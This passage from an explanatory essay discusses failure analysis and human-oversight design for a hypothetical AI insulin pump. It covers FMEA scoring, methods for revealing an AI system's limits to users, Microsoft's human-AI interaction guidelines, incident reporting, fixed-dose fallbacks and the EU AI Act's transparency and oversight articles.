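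Suppose a team gives the contaminated sample 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 7 for detectability, a product of 126. The uninterpretable alarm gets 5, 8 and 6, a product of 240, so it would come first. But the scores are only ranks. An 8 for likelihood means more likely than a 2, not necessarily four times as likely.

The ranks might stand for the following invented quantities. The contaminated sample happens once in 100,000 patient-days, staff miss it half the time, and it does 10,000 units of harm when missed. The alarm problem happens 2,000 times in the same period, staff fail to sort it out in time 40% of the time, and each failure does one unit of harm. The expected harm is 1 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 units from the sample and 2,000 × 0.4 × 1 = 800 from the alarm. The sample therefore does over six times as much expected harm as the alarm problem, although its score is only about half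 as high.

Multiplication also lets a team lower a score too easily. Adding an alarm might cut detectability from 8 to 4, which halves the product even though the failure is just as likely and severe. In a ward full of alarms, staff may miss the new one, so the 4 may be too optimistic. In 2019, carmakers' associations in America and Germany replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity. A hospital team could more simply require a design response for every failure that could kill, whatever its other scores.

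Both methods rely on guesswork. Nobody has run York's pump for 100,000 patient-days, so the likelihood scores are opinions. Writing them down is still useful, because if a nurse gives a failure a 2 and an engineer gives it an 8, they can discuss why they disagree.

### Larwood's questions about each exchange

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give teams a more systematic way to fill in such a table for systems that use AI. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in a project. Their method models the person and the machine each as a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The analyst draws the two cycles side by side and marks every point where something passes between them.

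At each of these points the analyst considers whether the person will use the machine's output as the designer intended, and how that output could be wrong. A nurse might ignore the pump's suggestions, or might use its blood-sugar forecast to decide whether a patient can leave intensive care, which nobody designed it for. Larwood and colleagues break down the ways the output could be wrong into six properties. The right-hand column applies these to the moment when York's pump shows a nurse a new dose, again with invented examples.

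| Property | What the analyst asks | Possible failure in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | Doses are good on average but poor for patients on dialysis |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | A meter reads too high in anaemic patients, who then get too much insulin |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | The pump suggests another dose after a restart because it has lost its earlier readings |
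| Stability | Can a small change in input greatly change the output? | Blood sugar hovers at the boundary between two scales, and the dose keeps jumping |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report doubt in its output? | A doubtful reading counts as much as a laboratory result |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gently near the edge of the operating domain? | A patient starts an unusual drug, and the doses become badly wrong |

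The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. A later step in the process can dampen a failure or make it worse. To keep small fluctuations from making the dose jump, the designer could have the pump move to the higher scale above 10.5 mmol/L and return only below 9.5.

The paper's only test is a worked example about an invented AI aid that suggests landing orders to air traffic controllers. A real incident inspired the example. In December 2023, a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. Larwood and colleagues consider what happens when the controller can't understand a suggestion, which they trace to unfamiliar data and to suggestions that change too often. The controller may ignore the aid from then on, or may follow the suggestion anyway.

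The example shows that analysts can carry out the method, but it can't show that they find more failures than they would with an ordinary FMEA, or that they find the important ones. A fair test would give the same design to two groups of analysts, one with the six questions and one without, and compare their lists with what later went wrong in use. Larwood and colleagues describe their questions as incomplete and expect others to add more. They also concede that one of their proposed remedies, a warning at the edge of the operating domain, could be difficult to trigger because the edge is hard to detect.

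### Seams: which limits to show the nurse

An analysis of this kind leaves a team with a long list of weaknesses, including some that it can't remove. Designers then have to decide which weaknesses to show users. "Seamful" design is an approach to this choice that came from research on wireless networks and other computing spread through everyday places. A classic example is a building map that shows where the Wi-Fi is weak, so that people can choose where to sit.

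*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to AI, defining a seam as a mismatch between what designers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system. In its example, a bank's software rejects a good customer with four active loans because developers have not updated it since a new regulation raised the limit from three to five. The software's explanation looks reasonable to the loan officer. If she knew that updates lag behind the rules, she would have a reason to ask for a manual review.

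Their process has three steps. First, the team imagines a breakdown, such as people relying too much on the system. Second, it asks what its own members could do to *cause* that breakdown, which produces more ideas than asking how to prevent it. The team writes down each resulting seam as an expectation and the reality that contradicts it. Third, it chooses which seams to reveal, showing one on the screen only if it helps the user act on the system's advice, argue against it or adapt it to another purpose.

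York's pump would have a seam of this kind if developers trained it on old records. Many intensive care units once kept blood sugar very low. In 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial of about 6,000 patients found that 27.5% of those under such tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% under looser control. A pump trained on doses given before 2009 would aim for a target that most doctors have abandoned, because its training assumed that past doses were good ones and the standard has since changed. The right response is to retrain the pump. But if it had learned only from patients who were fed continuously by tube, it would be useful to tell the nurse, who could then watch more closely when a patient starts eating meals.

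Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, mostly researchers, designers and other AI practitioners, and five loan officers. In online sessions averaging 65 minutes, the participants worked on fictional lending software. They wrote 85 seams and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 came from the stages after launch, such as when people enter data or use the results. This suggests that the method turns attention to the parts of a system that testing a model doesn't cover. Everyone wrote at least one seam, although only one person had known anything about the approach beforehand.

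Those results show that people can learn the process quickly and that they like it. But the facilitators supplied sample breakdowns and seams, and the benefits to users are the participants' own predictions. No loan officer made real or simulated decisions with and without the seams on display, so the study didn't measure whether showing them improves decisions. Hiding some seams is also part of the design. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining language models to non-experts, stresses this point, and one participant in the lending study worried about "seam bloat", in which a screen shows so many limits that users can't cope with them. A nurse watching several pumps would have even less attention to spare for them.

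### Microsoft's eighteen guidelines

The best-known general advice on designing for AI's mistakes comes mainly from Microsoft. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduces 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research to 18 short rules. They cover what a system should tell users at the start, how it should behave during use, what it should do when it is wrong and how it should handle change over time.

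Several of the guidelines apply directly to the pump, which should make clear how well it can do its job, make errors easy to correct, and tell staff when an update changes its behaviour. Guideline 10 is to limit what the system does when it is in doubt. An early draft also had separate rules on telling users when to take control and on falling back to a person. Amershi and colleagues found few examples of either in the products they examined, judged both to be instances of Guideline 10, and merged them into it. That is reasonable for an email filter, but a team designing an infusion pump should make them separate rules again, because much of the danger arises when the pump hands control to staff.

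To test the guidelines, 49 design practitioners looked for examples of them in 20 popular products, including music recommenders, shopping sites and voice assistants. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. The guideline to explain why the system did something was among those broken most often. The practitioners found examples of each guideline in most product categories, but reported none for Guideline 10 in the two social networks and none for the guideline on updating cautiously in the two activity trackers. The results are good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to consumer software and that designers can recognise them.

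In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran one survey for each guideline, with 1,300 participants in total. Participants read short descriptions of fictional office software that either followed the guideline or broke it. Sixteen of the 18 surveys worked as intended, and they showed that following a guideline affected how people felt about the products. Participants often preferred the version that followed the guideline because it gave them more control or seemed more reliable, though some preferred the other version out of concern for privacy. Li and colleagues also looked at whether following a guideline might make up for poor AI performance, but they detected no such interaction in most of the surveys.

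They left out healthcare because they thought experts should evaluate products that can cause extreme harm. People's preferences would in any case be a poor guide to safety, since a nurse may prefer a pump that interrupts her less. Users also differ. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, split data from 1,016 participants by five cognitive styles, including attitude to risk, because designers knew little about how such differences affect people's experience of AI. A cautious nurse and a confident one may respond differently to the same uncertainty marker, and averaging their responses would hide the difference.

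### A list holds only what someone imagined

All of these methods cover only the failures that the team thinks of. A team that has never watched a nurse disconnect a feeding tube for a scan may not think of it, and then it won't be scored. If failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution, as Koopman suspects of surprises on the road, most kinds will never be listed. A long table can even do harm if it leads a hospital to believe that the team has covered everything.

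Testing the system where people will use it exposes common problems but often misses rare ones. The field study in Thailand found problems with ceiling lights, slow connections and lost wages that laboratory accuracy tests had not revealed. But if a failure happens on average once in 10,000 patient-days, a trial of 1,000 patient-days has only about a 10% chance of encountering it.

Incident reporting can catch rarer failures, because it continues for as long as hospitals use the device. If 500 of the pumps were in use every day, the same failure would happen about 18 times a year. But somebody has to recognise it. Low blood sugar in a critically ill patient can look like part of the illness, so staff may never report a silent failure of the pump. If they reported one case in ten, the manufacturer would hear of about two a year, perhaps from different hospitals. The pump therefore needs to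 store every reading it used and the time each one arrived, so that investigators can find the cause.

Reports can add rows to the table that engineers would be unlikely to think of, such as the contaminated sample. Britain's National Patient Safety Agency warned hospitals in 2008 about blood samples drawn from lines that contained sugar solution, and a team designing an insulin pump today can read that warning before starting work.

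Health services are less prepared for reports about autonomous systems. The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* describes a project on how hospitals and regulators should investigate incidents involving these systems. The obstacles it lists include opaque technology, unforeseen failures and the number of agencies with some responsibility. The researchers are working with England's Care Quality Commission on a hypothetical case that they will use to rehearse an investigation. The case will probably be something like software that misses diagnoses in many patients' scans. Like the table, a rehearsal can cover only failures that someone has imagined, but it can still show whether people know whom to call.

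The third reply is a fallback that works whatever the cause. The old reading, the stopped feed and the contaminated sample all result in the patient getting more insulin than the body can use. A fixed limit on insulin per hour reduces the harm from all three, and from any other cause of overdose the team didn't think of. So does a separate blood-sugar sensor that cuts the dose when sugar falls below a set level. The sensor must not share a blood line with the pump's main reading, because contamination in that line could make both readings wrong.

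Such a fallback has drawbacks. Some very ill patients need unusually large doses, and if nurses often have to override the limit, they will get used to doing so. Stopping the insulin can also be unsafe, because a patient with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without it. The doctor could instead set a fallback dose for each patient when the drip starts. Designers still need to list the failures to find out that a plain "off" is the wrong fallback, so the replies supplement the table but can't replace it.

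### What the EU's AI Act would require

Parts of this work will become a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment before sale, or a safety component of such a device. York's pump would fall into that class.

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to make the system transparent enough for the "deployer", here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state what the system is for, how accurate it is, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could reduce that accuracy or endanger health. Where appropriate, they must also state how it performs for particular groups of people. They must describe the arrangements for human oversight and the maintenance the system needs. A good failure table would supply much of this text. But the article covers only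 known or foreseeable circumstances, and these appear in instructions that a nurse is unlikely to open during a night shift.

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse what it does, and to stop it in a safe state. The article explicitly requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias. For the pump, the stop control should probably switch to the doctor's fallback dose, since giving no drug at all may not be safe.

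The law doesn't specify how a manufacturer should prove that a tired nurse can do all this. One reasonable test would be to give nurses the pump in a simulated ward, introduce the failures from the team's table without warning, and record how many the nurses notice and how long they take.

These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, so it would apply to the pump. That could still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving most of the high-risk requirements for medical devices to the EU's device legislation.
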